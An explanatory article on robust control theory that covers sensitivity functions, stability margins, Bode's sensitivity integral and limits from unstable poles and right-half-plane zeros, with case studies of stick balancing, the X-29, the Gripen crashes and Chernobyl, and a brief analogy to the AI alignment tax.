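# What robust control theory says about the unavoidable price of guaranteed safety

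## What do performance, robustness and a guarantee mean in a feedback loop?

Control engineering is the design of systems that regulate other systems, such as an autopilot that holds an aircraft level or a thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees. Most of these controllers use feedback: a sensor measures the regulated system, and the controller computes a correction from the difference between the measurement and the desired value. Robust control theory is the branch that deals with errors in the engineer's model. A robust design must keep working when the real system differs from the model by any amount within a stated range, and engineers can use the theory to calculate how much ordinary performance they lose by meeting this requirement. AI developers face a similar trade-off when a safety measure makes a trained model less capable.

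Åström and Kumar (2014), in *Control*, a survey of the field's history, trace feedback from ancient water clocks to the speed governor that James Watt patented for the steam engine in 1788. They credit it with reducing the effect of disturbances, making good systems from bad components and stabilising unstable systems. Its main drawback is that it can itself cause instability, because a correction takes time to act, and one that arrives half a cycle late adds to the error it should cancel.

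### The loop and its two sensitivity functions

The system being controlled is called the plant, P. The controller, C, is the rule that turns measurements into actions; if the rule came from training, it is usually called a policy. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990), in *Feedback Control Theory*, illustrate these parts with the Keck telescope in Hawaii, whose ten-metre mirror consists of 36 hexagonal segments. Three pistons push on the back of each segment, and sensors in the gaps measure how far neighbouring segments are out of line. The controller drives the pistons so that the segments form one smooth surface. The disturbances are gusts of wind, the cooling night air, and gravity, whose direction relative to the mirror changes as the telescope turns. Errors in the sensor readings are called measurement noise.

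Such a loop is easy to analyse because a sine wave at the input of a linear system produces a sine wave of the same frequency at the output, with a different size and a delay. At each frequency, one complex number records both the change in size (the gain) and the delay (the phase), and these numbers together form the frequency response. Engineers measure frequency, ω, in radians per second; one cycle per second is about 6.3 rad/s. The loop transfer function L = PC is the combined frequency response of the plant and controller, and describes how a sine wave changes in one trip through both.

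Write r for the desired output, y for the actual output, d for a disturbance that adds to the output and n for the sensor noise. The controller acts on r − y − n, so

y = L(r − y − n) + d.

Solving for y gives

y = T·r + S·d − T·n, with S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L).

With feedback, a disturbance d contributes S·d to the output instead of d, where S is the sensitivity function. Feedback reduces the disturbance to a tenth where |S| is 0.1 and amplifies it where |S| is above 1. The complementary sensitivity function, T, gives the closed-loop response to commands and to sensor noise. S also determines how much an error in the model of the plant P affects T. Doyle and colleagues show that the relative change in T is S times a small relative change in P, so where S is 0.1, a one per cent error in the plant gain changes the closed-loop response by only a tenth of a per cent.

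S and T always add up to 1. If L = 9 at some frequency, then S = 0.1 and T = 0.9, so the loop removes nine tenths of the disturbance and passes nine tenths of the sensor noise into the output. Chen's *Essentials of Control Systems* describes this as a direct conflict between design goals, since rejecting disturbances takes a large L and ignoring noise takes a small one. Disturbances are mostly slow and sensor noise is mostly fast, so designers make L large at low frequencies and small at high ones. In between, |L| passes through 1, and the phase of L determines how close 1 + L comes to zero. Some amplification of disturbances is normal in this region, and Bode's sensitivity integral fixes how much of it a loop must have.

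### Unstable poles and right-half-plane zeros

Two features account for much of why some plants are harder to control than others. Both come from writing P as a ratio of two polynomials in a complex variable s. The roots of the denominator are the poles. A pole at s = p corresponds to a mode of the plant that evolves by itself as e^(pt), so if p is positive, the mode grows and the plant is unstable.

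A stick balanced on a palm, for example, has a pole at p = √(g/length), where g is the acceleration of gravity (Stein, 2003). A one-metre stick has p of about 3 per second and a 30-centimetre stick about 6, so short sticks fall before a person can react. The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, had a pole as large as 6 per second in some flight conditions. At that rate a small pitching error doubles every 0.12 seconds.

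The roots of the numerator are the zeros. When a zero z is a positive number, engineers call it a right-half-plane zero, and the plant's response to a steady push then spends part of its time going the wrong way. An aircraft that starts to climb does this, as MathWorks' *What Are Non-Minimum Phase Systems?* explains. The raised elevator pushes the tail down to bring the nose up, and the same force lowers the whole aircraft slightly before the wings gain lift. Maciejowski (2017) lists other cases, among them the flow of water into a boiler and the effect of a currency devaluation on the balance of payments. Chen has a short proof that the wrong-way movement is unavoidable. If a stable plant has a zero at z > 0, its response y(t) to a unit step satisfies

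∫₀^∞ y(t)·e^(−zt) dt = 0.

The weight e^(−zt) is always positive, so if y is positive at some times, it must be negative at others. When z is small, the weight decays slowly and y can stay negative for a long time. A controller that responds strongly to the early movement of y is responding to a change with the wrong sign.

According to the textbook chapter *Frequency Domain Design*, only redesigning the plant can move its poles, because sensors and actuators don't affect them. The zeros, however, depend on where the sensors and actuators attach. *Multivariable Feedback Control* (Skogestad and Postlethwaite, 2005) describes a two-input plant whose right-half-plane zero disappears when the designer adds a third input. Changing the hardware may therefore remove a limit that applies to every controller.

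### Margins

A feedback loop is on the edge of instability when L = −1 at some frequency. A sine wave at that frequency comes back multiplied by −1, and the controller flips its sign again by subtracting the measurement, so the wave returns unchanged and sustains itself forever. At that frequency, 1 + L is zero, so S is infinite.

Engineers draw L(jω) as a curve in the complex plane, one point per frequency, and call it the Nyquist plot. For a stable loop the curve avoids −1 and circles it counterclockwise exactly as many times as L has unstable poles. A gradual change in the plant that adds no unstable poles can destabilise the loop only by dragging the curve across −1. How far the curve stays from that point is therefore a measure of safety, and there are two traditional ways to state it:

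- The gain margin (GM) is the factor by which the loop's gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable. If the curve crosses the negative real axis at −0.5, the gain margin is 2.
- The phase margin (PM) is the extra phase lag that the loop tolerates at the frequency where |L| = 1. Divided by that frequency, it gives the longest extra time delay that the loop survives.

Skogestad and Postlethwaite say that designs typically require a gain margin above 2 and a phase margin above 30 degrees. An unstable plant also has a lower gain margin, which limits how far the gain can fall, because too little feedback leaves the unstable mode growing.

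The gain margin and the phase margin each measure the distance to −1 in only one direction, so Doyle and colleagues warn that both can be large while the curve passes close to −1 elsewhere. For example, a curve might cross the real axis at −0.4 and the unit circle 60 degrees away from −1, but pass through −0.95 − 0.15j in between. Its gain margin is 2.5 and its phase margin is 60 degrees, both excellent, yet a 4 per cent increase in gain combined with 9 degrees of extra lag moves that point to −1.

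The sensitivity function S removes this blind spot. The distance from −1 to the point L(jω) is |1 + L(jω)|, which equals 1/|S(jω)|. The shortest distance from −1 to the curve is therefore 1/M, where M is the peak of |S|. So M is both the largest factor by which the loop amplifies a disturbance and the inverse of the loop's distance from instability.

Bounds on both margins follow by geometry. Where the curve crosses the negative real axis at −1/GM, its distance from −1 is 1 − 1/GM. This must be at least 1/M, which rearranges to

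GM ≥ M/(M − 1).

Where the curve crosses the unit circle, its straight-line distance from −1 is 2·sin(PM/2). This too must be at least 1/M, so

PM ≥ 2·arcsin(1/(2M)).

If M = 1.75, the curve stays at least 0.57 from −1, the gain margin is at least 1.75/0.75 = 2.33, and the phase margin is at least 2·arcsin(0.286), or about 33 degrees. Stein found that 1.75 was the smallest peak any controller could achieve for the X-29, given the aircraft's hardware and the speed of response its designers wanted. Military specifications were a gain margin of 2 and a phase margin of 45 degrees. A peak of 1.75 guarantees the required gain margin but not the required phase margin, and the best phase margin of Stein's prototype loop was 35 degrees.

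The bounds are lower limits, and real loops can exceed them. The table compares the bounds with two loops from Skogestad and Postlethwaite. Both loops use PI control, in which the controller responds to the present error and to its accumulated sum.

| Loop | Peak M | GM at least | PM at least | Actual GM | Actual PM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable process, PI control | 1.19 | 6.3 | 50° | 18.7 | 59.5° |
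| Process with a right-half-plane zero, PI control | 3.92 | 1.3 | 15° | 1.63 | 19.4° |

The unstable process has the larger margins here because its actuators and sensors are fast compared with its growing mode. Instability by itself therefore does not make a loop fragile.

### Average cost and worst-case cost

A designer who wants errors to be small has to choose a measure of size. Let G be the frequency response from the disturbances to the error. The H2 norm adds up its square over all frequencies:

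‖G‖₂ = [ (1/2π) ∫ |G(jω)|² dω ]^(1/2).

This equals the root-mean-square error when the disturbance is white noise, that is, random noise with equal power at every frequency. The H∞ norm takes the peak instead:

‖G‖∞ = max over ω of |G(jω)|.

The peak M of the sensitivity function S is its H∞ norm, ‖S‖∞. This is the largest factor by which the feedback loop can enlarge any disturbance, where a signal's size is the square root of its energy.

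The two norms can rank designs very differently. Skogestad and Postlethwaite compare the responses 1/(εs + 1) and εs/(s² + εs + 1) for small ε. Both have an H∞ norm of 1. With ε = 0.02, the first has an H2 norm of 5, because it passes nearly everything up to 50 rad/s. The second has an H2 norm of only 0.1, because its response is a narrow resonance at 1 rad/s. The second is therefore fifty times better against random noise, but no better against a sine wave at exactly 1 rad/s.

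A designer who minimises the H2 norm can therefore accept a tall spike as long as it is narrow, and LQG controllers, which minimise this kind of average, have no guaranteed margins. Minimising the H∞ norm lowers the peak, but improvements at other frequencies don't reduce the norm, even where most disturbances occur.

Robust control mostly uses the H∞ norm. Skogestad and Postlethwaite's technical reason is that the H∞ norm of two systems in series is at most the product of their separate norms. An engineer who knows only a bound on the size of the plant's unknown part can therefore treat that part as another component in the loop and bound its effect on the whole. The H2 norm lacks this property. For example, 1/(s + 0.5) has an H2 norm of 1, but two copies in series have an H2 norm of 1.41.

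### What a guarantee covers

Doyle and colleagues call a controller robust with respect to some characteristic of the loop, such as stability, if that characteristic holds for every plant in a given set. This set is called the uncertainty set, and a guarantee covers all the plants in it and no others. When the characteristic is stability, the property is called robust stability. When the loop must also meet a performance specification for every plant in the set, the property is called robust performance.

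An exercise in their book gives a simple example of a guarantee. The plant is 1/(s − a), where the engineer does not know a, and the controller multiplies the error by 10. The closed loop has a single pole, at a − 10. The pole is negative whenever a is below 10, so the loop is stable for all of these infinitely many plants, including some that are highly unstable without feedback. At a = 10.1 the guarantee no longer applies, and the output does grow.

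With a = 0, which is well inside the set, the loop transfer function is 10/s. It has size 1 at 10 rad/s and a phase margin of 90 degrees, or 1.57 radians, so the loop remains stable with an added time delay of up to about 0.157 seconds. A delay of 0.16 seconds makes it unstable. The guarantee for all a below 10 still holds, but it covers only plants without a delay.

Choosing the set therefore requires a judgement about the world that no proof can supply. Skogestad and Postlethwaite point out that a model's error always exceeds 100 per cent at high enough frequencies, and that the usual sets exclude sensor failures, actuator failures and changes in the control objective. They also reject representing model errors as extra random noise added to a single model. Independent noise can increase the output of a stable linear loop but cannot make the loop unstable. A model error can, because its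 effect depends on the controller's own actions and feeds back through the loop.

A larger set of possible plants gives a stronger guarantee but leaves the designer less freedom. Skogestad and Postlethwaite concede that when the worst plant in the set rarely or never occurs, optimising average performance or adapting the controller during operation may give better results.

### What people mean when they say that safety costs performance

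In control theory, the nominal cost is the average cost when the plant and the noise are exactly as modelled. The price of robustness is the increase in nominal cost from using a controller that meets a worst-case requirement instead of the one that minimises nominal cost. If the minimum is 100 and the robust controller's nominal cost is 108, the price is 8 per cent. The price can be zero but never negative, because no controller can have a nominal cost below the minimum.

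In machine learning, the safety tax, or alignment tax, is the general capability that a model loses through a safety measure, such as the drop in its mathematics score after training to refuse dangerous requests. It compares a model with the safety measure to the same model without it. Nobody has shown that the model without the measure is the best possible, so the safety tax can be negative.

A reported loss of either sort supports quite different conclusions depending on where it comes from. Some losses bind every controller. If the plant has a right-half-plane zero, then P(z) = 0 and S(z) = 1/(1 + 0·C(z)) = 1, whatever C is. For a stable S, a theorem of complex analysis puts the peak of |S| over real frequencies at or above its size at any point in the right half-plane, so M is at least 1. An unstable pole p in the same plant makes matters worse. S must then be zero at p, and one can write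 it as (s − p)/(s + p) times a remainder. The factor (s − p)/(s + p) has size 1 at every real frequency, so the remainder has the same peak as S, and its size at z gives

M ≥ (z + p)/|z − p|.

*Lecture 7 FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (2019), a set of course slides from Automatic Control LTH at Lund University, applies this to a bicycle that steers with its rear wheel. The bicycle has an unstable pole at about 2.6 per second and a zero at about 3.3 times its speed in metres per second. The bound on M is a harmless 1.4 at 5 m/s, but it rises to 2.3 at 2 m/s and to above 8 at 1 m/s, which leaves almost no margin. These bounds apply to any rider or computer. Steering with the front wheel moves the zero out of the right half-plane, which removes the bound.

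Other losses come from a particular way of designing the controller. The loop in the table with a peak of 3.92 was tuned with the Ziegler–Nichols rules, a standard method for tuning PI controllers. Halving the controller's gain, with everything else unchanged, lowers the peak to about 1.9 and raises the phase margin from 19 to about 47 degrees. It also slows the response, with |L| falling to 1 at 0.14 rad/s instead of 0.24. The peak of 3.92 therefore resulted from the tuning rules and is not a loss that every controller for that plant must incur.

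Conservatism is a loss that comes from the proof, when a guarantee covers cases that cannot occur or rests on a loose bound. In the plant 1/(s − a) with a controller gain of 10, the loop is stable for every a below 10. A standard robustness test treats a as a deviation from a nominal plant with a = 0 and uses only the size of the deviation, not its sign. It requires |a|/10 < 1, so it certifies only values between −10 and 10. A plant with a = −50 settles quickly even without control, and the loop around it is stable, but it fails the test because the test treats −50 and +50 alike, and the loop is unstable at +50. Taking a = −100 as the nominal plant changes the condition to |a + 100| < 110, which certifies everything from −210 to 10 with the same controller and the same plants.

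Changing the controller to satisfy such a test worsens performance. To certify a = −50 from the nominal value of zero, the designer would have to raise the gain from 10 to more than 50. The loop would then pass sensor noise over a band five times as wide, to protect against plants that the designer already knew could not occur.

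## What limit does Bode's sensitivity integral put on every controller?

Bode's sensitivity integral sets a limit that depends on the unstable poles in the loop. No choice of controller can lower this limit, whereas a better proof can remove the loss due to conservatism.

The engineer Hendrik Bode published the integral in 1945, in a book on feedback amplifiers. Isaac Horowitz applied it to control systems in the 1960s, and Freudenberg and Looze extended it to unstable plants in the 1980s (Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin, *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control*, 1997).

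### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that the closed loop is stable and that the loop transfer function L has unstable poles p₁, …, pₙ. Then

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π(p₁ + … + pₙ).

If L has no unstable poles, the integral is zero. Complex poles come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel, so only their growth rates contribute to the integral. Stein notes that the sum includes any unstable poles of the controller, so an unstable controller can only raise the total.

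The theorem has three conditions:

- The plant and the controller are linear and do not change over time. (Seron and colleagues also derive counterparts for nonlinear loops.)
- The closed loop is stable.
- At high frequencies L falls at least as fast as 1/s². If the loop contains a time delay, 1/s is enough.

The proof integrates ln S around a closed path that runs up the imaginary axis from −jR to jR and returns along a semicircle of radius R through the right half-plane. By Cauchy's theorem, this integral is zero if ln S is smooth everywhere inside the path. ln S fails to be smooth only where S is infinite or zero. S is never infinite in the right half-plane because the closed loop is stable, and the zeros of S there are the unstable poles of L.

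If L has no unstable poles, Cauchy's theorem applies directly. For large s, L is close to a/s² for some constant a, so ln S = −ln(1 + L) is close to −a/s². The semicircle has length πR, so it contributes at most about π|a|/R, which vanishes as R grows. The integral along the imaginary axis must therefore be zero. The imaginary part of ln S changes sign between ω and −ω, so it cancels. The real part, ln|S|, has the same value at both, so the theorem's integral is half of what remains and is also zero.

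If L has an unstable pole p, then S(p) = 0 and ln S is infinite at a point inside the path. We can avoid this by writing S as (s − p)/(s + p) times a remainder, S̃, and integrating ln S̃ instead. S̃ has the same size as S on the imaginary axis but is not zero at p. On the large semicircle, ln S̃ is close to 2p/s, which shrinks only as fast as the semicircle lengthens, so the semicircle contributes −2πjp however large R becomes. The imaginary axis contributes 2j times the integral of ln|S|. The two contributions must add up to zero, so the integral is πp.

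*Lecture 16* (Frazzoli, 2011) uses the same argument to show that the integral is lower by πκ/2 when L falls only as κ/s. For L = 9/(s + 1), the integral is −9π/2, and S is (s + 1)/(s + 10), whose magnitude is below 1 at every frequency, so the loop never amplifies a disturbance. But real actuators, sensors and computers add lags. With an actuator lag of a hundredth of a second, L becomes 9/((s + 1)(0.01s + 1)), which falls as 1/s². The integral is then zero, and the loop amplifies every disturbance above 23 rad/s.

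In *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) derive the theorem without contour integrals. They write S as the product of factors (s − p) for the open-loop poles, divided by the product of factors (s − q) for the closed-loop poles. Each pair of real poles p and q contributes (π/2)(|p| − |q|) to the integral, and complex poles contribute in the same way through their real parts. The integral therefore measures how much faster the closed-loop poles are than the open-loop ones.

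When L falls as 1/s² or faster, feedback cannot change the sum of the poles. If the controller moves an unstable pole from +6 to −6, the other poles must together move 12 units to the right, towards instability. The closed-loop poles all lie in the left half-plane, so the sizes of their real parts add up to minus the sum of the open-loop poles. When this is substituted into the integral, the stable open-loop poles cancel and each unstable one counts twice, so the integral equals (π/2)·2p = πp.

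### Suppression in one band, amplification in another

The logarithm of |S| is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. By the theorem, the negative and positive areas under this curve are equal in size for a stable plant. Suppose the controller reduces disturbances to a tenth of their size from 0 to 1 rad/s. The area there is −ln 10, or −2.3, so the loop must have a positive area of 2.3 at other frequencies. Spreading that area evenly from 1 to 10 rad/s amplifies disturbances in that range by a factor of 1.29, while spreading it evenly from 1 to 3 rad/s amplifies them by a factor of 3.2.

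An unstable pole at p = 1 adds π to the positive area, raising it to 5.4. The same two factors become 1.8 and 15.

Stein compares the integral to the conservation laws of physics and calls the conserved quantity "dirt". He pictures the control designer digging a ditch, where every shovelful taken from one place ends up in a heap at another. Design methods such as LQG and H∞ optimisation are more powerful digging machines that let the designer shape the heap precisely but not change its volume.

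The Nyquist plot shows why some loops must amplify disturbances. Amplification occurs at frequencies where |1 + L| is below 1, which is where the curve lies inside the circle of radius 1 around −1. This circle passes through the origin. As the frequency rises, a loop that falls as 1/s² approaches the origin from the direction of −1, with a phase lag near 180 degrees, so it must enter the circle. The loop 9/(s + 1) never lags by more than 90 degrees and stays outside. Seron and colleagues point out that a loop with a time delay spirals around the origin, so it enters and leaves the circle infinitely many times.

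The amplification also reduces robustness, because a higher peak M means the curve passes closer to −1. Suppressing low-frequency disturbances more strongly therefore usually reduces the margins.

Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy, in *What's New is What's Old*, measured this trade on a satellite's reaction wheel, a motor-driven flywheel that turns the satellite by spinning faster or slower. They varied the controller's bandwidth from half of the nominal design to one and a half times that design and calculated the margins:

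| Bandwidth | Peak M | Gain margin | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.34 | 5.1 | 61° |
| 75% | 1.58 | 3.3 | 53° |
| 100% | 1.92 | 2.5 | 44° |
| 125% | 2.43 | 1.9 | 35° |
| 150% | 3.29 | 1.6 | 26° |

The faster designs cancelled slow friction in the wheel better, but they amplified disturbances between 1 and 2 rad/s much more. On a satellite, some disturbances fall in this band, including noise from the star trackers that measure its orientation. Ruth and colleagues conclude that pointing can be most accurate at a bandwidth well below the highest that the usual margin rules permit, and they describe using the integral to retune several NASA satellites. In such cases the more cautious controller is both more robust and more accurate overall.

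### Can the loop spread the amplification thinly?

The theorem sets the area above zero but not its height. Since the frequency axis is infinite, a designer could in principle spread the amplification over a band so wide that |S| hardly exceeds 1 anywhere. The loop with the fast actuator comes close. It reduces slow disturbances to a tenth, yet |S| peaks at only about 1.06 because the amplification extends over hundreds of radians per second.

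Stein argues that few physical loops can hold ln|S| at a small value ε over a wide band. To do so, the curve L must follow a circle of radius about 1 − ε around −1 throughout the band. Both its gain and its phase must follow this path precisely, so making L small isn't enough. The loop must do this at frequencies where the engineer no longer knows how the hardware behaves, because models usually leave out much of the effect of structural vibration, computer sampling and limited actuator power.

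Stein calls the frequency up to which the loop can follow its design the available bandwidth, Ω. Above Ω the designer can guarantee only that |L| falls off quickly. The hardware determines Ω before anyone designs a controller, and it is always finite. Almost all of the area must then lie between 0 and Ω:

∫₀^Ω ln|S(jω)| dω ≈ π(p₁ + … + pₙ).

The approximation ignores whatever area lies above Ω. Seron and colleagues bound this remainder. If |L| is at most δ(Ω/ω)² above Ω, with δ below one half, the area there is at most 1.5·δΩ. Now require |S| to stay below α up to a frequency ω₁. Somewhere between ω₁ and Ω, the loop must then have a peak M with

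ln M ≥ [π(p₁ + … + pₙ) + ω₁·ln(1/α) − 1.5·δΩ]/(Ω − ω₁).

Suppose the plant is stable, δ = 0.1, and the designer wants to reduce disturbances to a tenth of their original size. Doing so over the lowest tenth of the available bandwidth forces a sensitivity peak of only 1.09. Over the lowest quarter the peak is 1.8, and over the lowest half it is 7.4. The forced peak therefore rises steeply as the loop uses more of its available bandwidth.

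A digital controller can't spread the increase in sensitivity over an unlimited frequency range, even in theory. In a companion paper, Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) derive the theorem for loops that act only at sampling instants, h seconds apart. With frequency in radians per second, the integral of ln|S| is still πp for each unstable pole, but the range ends at π/h. For one unstable pole, the average of ln|S| is therefore p·h, and the peak is at least e^(ph). This limit is mild by itself, since p = 6 and 80 samples a second require a peak of only 1.08. But the hardware usually becomes unpredictable at a much lower frequency than π/h.

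### Balancing a stick

Stein used the finite integral to explain why people can balance long sticks but not short ones. The stick responds well at high frequencies, so the limit comes from the person's eyes, nerves and arms. He put a person's available bandwidth at about 2 cycles per second, or 10 to 15 rad/s.

Suppose that the person wants only to stay as far from instability as possible and doesn't care about accuracy. The best strategy is then to make |S| equal to the same value at every frequency from 0 to Ω, since lowering it anywhere would raise it elsewhere. If |S| = M on this range and 1 above it, the integral is Ω·ln M. Setting this equal to πp gives

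min|S| = e^(πp/Ω), with p = √(g/length).

This is the smallest peak that the person can achieve. With Ω at exactly 2 cycles per second, or 4π rad/s, the exponent is simply p/4:

| Stick length | p (per second) | Smallest peak of \|S\| | Distance from −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.57 |
| 1 m | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| 45 cm | 4.7 | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| 30 cm | 5.7 | 4.2 | 0.24 |
| 10 cm | 9.9 | 11.9 | 0.08 |

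With the 10-centimetre stick, the curve stays within 0.08 of −1 throughout the available bandwidth, and an error of about 9 per cent in the strength or timing of the person's response is enough to make the loop unstable. With the 30-centimetre stick, it takes an error of 19 to 32 per cent, depending on the frequency. Stein's own curves rise sharply for sticks shorter than a foot and a half (about 45 centimetres).

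These numbers depend on a rough estimate of Ω. If Ω is 15 rad/s instead of 12.6, the smallest peak for the 30-centimetre stick falls from 4.2 to 3.3. The smallest peak depends only on the ratio p/Ω, so a better strategy cannot lower it, but a longer stick (smaller p) or a faster balancer (larger Ω) can.

### The X-29

The same calculation applies to the X-29, a forward-swept-wing aircraft. An aircraft is unstable in pitch when the lift acts ahead of its centre of gravity. When the nose rises, the lift increases and pushes it up further. Designers accept this because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes downwards, which wastes lift and adds weight. The X-29's designers intended it to be slightly unstable at supersonic speeds, where it would benefit most. But lift acts further forward at subsonic speeds, so the X-29 was highly unstable there, with p up to 6 per second.

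Stein examined the hardware to find the available bandwidth, Ω. The gyroscopes were reliable up to about 120 rad/s, the airflow over the control surfaces up to about 100 and the hydraulic actuators up to about 70. The computers took 80 samples a second, which was enough for accurate control up to 30 or 40 rad/s. The fuselage began to bend at about 40 rad/s, in a way that varied with fuel load and manoeuvre. He therefore set Ω at 40 rad/s.

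The aircraft also had to follow commands well up to 3 rad/s. Stein assumed that |S| rises in proportion to frequency up to this point and then stays flat at M as far as 40 rad/s. The rising part lowers the integral by exactly 3, because the integral of ln(ω/3) from 0 to 3 is −3. The finite integral then reads

40·ln M − 3 = 6π,

so ln M = (6π + 3)/40 = 0.546 and M is about 1.73. Stein gives 1.75.

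The instability accounts for most of this peak. With no performance requirement, M would still be e^(6π/40), or 1.60, so the designers could gain little by making the aircraft respond more slowly. By the formula that connects M with the phase margin, guaranteeing the required 45 degrees needs a peak of at most 1.31. This would have taken either an available bandwidth of 82 rad/s or an unstable pole of about 2.4.

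Stein's formula leaves out any contribution from the region above Ω, so it makes the limit look slightly stricter than it is. If |L| is 0.1 at 40 rad/s and then falls as 1/ω², the bound of Seron and colleagues allows up to 6 of the 22 units of area to lie above 40 rad/s. The smallest possible peak is then about 1.49 instead of 1.73, which guarantees a phase margin of 39 degrees, still less than required.

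Several teams worked on the control system with modern optimisation software, and none found a controller that met the specification. According to Stein, the teams realised that the limit was real only late in the project, after heated arguments. The aircraft flew because the authorities relaxed the specification for it. Engineers then measured its margins in flight, and the measured loop closely matched the one Stein had derived from the integral. The X-29 completed 374 test flights without an accident before its retirement in 1992.

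Stein's rule of thumb from this case is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole. At that ratio, the smallest possible sensitivity peak is e^(π/10), or about 1.37, even with no performance requirement. The X-29's ratio was 6.7.

### Right-half-plane zeros and delays

Right-half-plane zeros impose a separate limit, which holds even when the available bandwidth is infinite. It follows from the interpolation constraints. Every stabilising controller must give S(p) = 0 and T(p) = 1 at an unstable pole p of the plant, and S(z) = 1 and T(z) = 0 at a right-half-plane zero z. A controller cannot avoid these constraints by cancelling the pole or the zero. If it cancelled an unstable pole, for example, the growing mode would remain in the plant, but the feedback would no longer act on it.

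These conditions gave the bicycle with rear-wheel steering its minimum peak. Seron and colleagues turn them into a statement about all frequencies. For a real zero z and a single unstable pole p,

∫₋∞^∞ ln|S(jω)| · z/(z² + ω²) dω = π·ln|(z + p)/(z − p)|.

If the plant has no unstable pole, the right side is zero. The weight z/(z² + ω²) becomes small well above z, and the total area under it is only π. Amplification at very high frequencies therefore adds almost nothing to the integral, so the designer cannot use it to offset suppression at low frequencies.

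Suppose that |S| stays below α from 0 to ω₁. This band has a weight of Θ = 2·arctan(ω₁/z), which leaves π − Θ for all other frequencies. For a stable plant, it follows that

M ≥ (1/α)^(Θ/(π − Θ)).

If a controller must cut disturbances to 10% of their size at all frequencies up to a tenth of the zero's frequency, the sensitivity peak must be at least 1.17. Extending that range to half the zero's frequency raises the minimum peak to 2.6, and extending it to the full frequency raises it to 10. At twice the zero's frequency, the minimum is about 240, which is too high for any real loop. A right-half-plane zero therefore limits how fast a useful controller can be. An unstable pole sets a minimum speed, because the controller must be fast enough to stabilize the growing mode. When the zero and the pole are close together, no speed satisfies both requirements, and the right side of the integral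 equation becomes very large.

Seron and colleagues give the example of an inverted pendulum on a moving carriage. If the only sensor measures the carriage's position, any method of estimating the pendulum's angle has a sensitivity peak of at least 40 decibels, a factor of 100. They conclude that engineers should install a sensor that measures the angle directly rather than look for a better estimator.

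A time delay τ does not change the total in Bode's integral. Its effect appears in T, the response to commands and noise. The controller cannot remove the delay, so T contains the factor e^(−sτ). Multiplying T by e^(sτ) takes the delay out and leaves the size of T unchanged at every real frequency. At the unstable pole, where T(p) = 1, the product equals e^(pτ). By the theorem behind the bicycle's bound, the peak over real frequencies must be at least this large, so

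max|T| ≥ e^(pτ).

With a delay of 0.2 seconds, this minimum is 1.9 for a one-metre stick, 3.1 for a 30-centimetre stick and 7.2 for a 10-centimetre stick. The argument doesn't use the available bandwidth, yet it ranks the sticks in the same order. If |T| peaks at 7.2, a 14 per cent error (1/7.2) in the loop's response at the peak frequency can make the loop unstable.

Stein deliberately left these constraints out of his lecture. He thought finite bandwidth mattered more in practice than right-half-plane zeros, although the mathematics of zeros is more elegant.

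### Bounded actuators

All these results assume a linear loop, in which the actuators can push as hard and as fast as the controller commands. Real actuators have limits, and Stein stresses that a controller can then stabilise an unstable plant only locally, for disturbances that are not too large.

In the simplest unstable plant, the state x follows dx/dt = px + u, where p is positive and the control u can never exceed U in size. If x is larger than U/p, px is larger than U, and x keeps growing even when the controller pushes back at full force. The controller can recover only from states below U/p. No algorithm can enlarge this region, although a bad one can shrink it.

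Limits on actuator speed have a similar effect. Stein simulated his X-29 controller with limits on how fast the control surfaces could move. After small commands, the aircraft overshot by about 100 per cent and then settled. Larger commands drove the surfaces to their maximum speed, and commands slightly larger than those made the aircraft diverge. Stein suggests treating a speed limit as a reduction in the bandwidth available for large movements. If such a limit cut the X-29's available bandwidth from 40 to 20 rad/s, the smallest possible sensitivity peak would rise from 1.7 to 3.0.

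Stein illustrated the danger with two accidents. Investigators had not finished investigating the first when he gave his lecture in December 1989, and a later inquiry changed the account of the second.

#### The JAS 39 Gripen

The JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter built by Saab, has an instability about half as fast as the X-29's. A prototype crashed on landing in February 1989. Stein cited press reports that attributed the crash to the limited speed of the control surfaces. Saab redesigned the control software, but a second Gripen crashed during an air display over Stockholm in August 1993. The same pilot flew both aircraft and survived both crashes.

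In *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the Swedish accident investigation board (Statens haverikommission) blames deficiencies in the control system for both crashes. In the second, the pilot pushed the stick fully to the right to roll out of a slow left turn. The control surfaces reached their maximum speed and fell behind his commands. He corrected for the unexpected movements, but each correction took effect too late and made the next swing larger, which is called a pilot-induced oscillation. Within about two and a half seconds, the swings in pitch were too large for the control system to stop. The aircraft had a warning for this condition, but Saab had delayed all warnings by about a second to prevent false alarms, and this one appeared only after the pilot had lost control.

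The board's analysis supports Stein's point. The pilot and the automatic stabilisation share the same control surfaces, so an unstable aircraft must always reserve part of the surfaces' movement for stabilisation. But the board also notes that pilot-induced oscillations occur in conventional aircraft, and that an aerodynamically stable aircraft can have an unstable control system. The immediate cause was that the Gripen's software let the pilot command more than the surfaces could deliver.

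The developers had known the aircraft could stall in this way, but had judged the margin sufficient because they assumed no pilot would steer so abruptly. In effect, they had chosen an uncertainty set for the pilot's behaviour, and the steering at the air display fell outside it. The board considered their judgement reasonable, but thought Saab's own data on speed limits should have led to a deeper analysis.

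FlightGlobal reported that Saab then added filters that restrict the pilot's commands when the control surfaces approach their maximum speed. Stein later noted that this redesign was successful. The filters kept the aircraft within the surfaces' existing limits by giving the pilot less freedom in extreme manoeuvres.

#### Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986 was unstable at low power. When more of its cooling water turned into steam, the nuclear reaction became stronger and produced still more steam. From the final rise in power, Stein estimated an unstable pole of between 1.5 and 2 per second, about the same as for a three-metre stick. A person can balance such a stick by hand, but the reactor's control rods, which absorb neutrons to slow the reaction, moved much more slowly than a hand. They moved in at their maximum speed and could not stop the rise.

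Stein took his facts from a 1986 seminar and put much of the blame on the operators. He wrote that the rules prohibited sustained operation below 700 megawatts and that the operators switched off safety circuits that would have shut the reactor down in time. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency revised these points in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). No rule had prohibited such operation, although the group thought one should have. The operators had followed their procedures when they blocked one of the automatic shutdowns. The group also withdrew its earlier claim that this shutdown would have saved the reactor.

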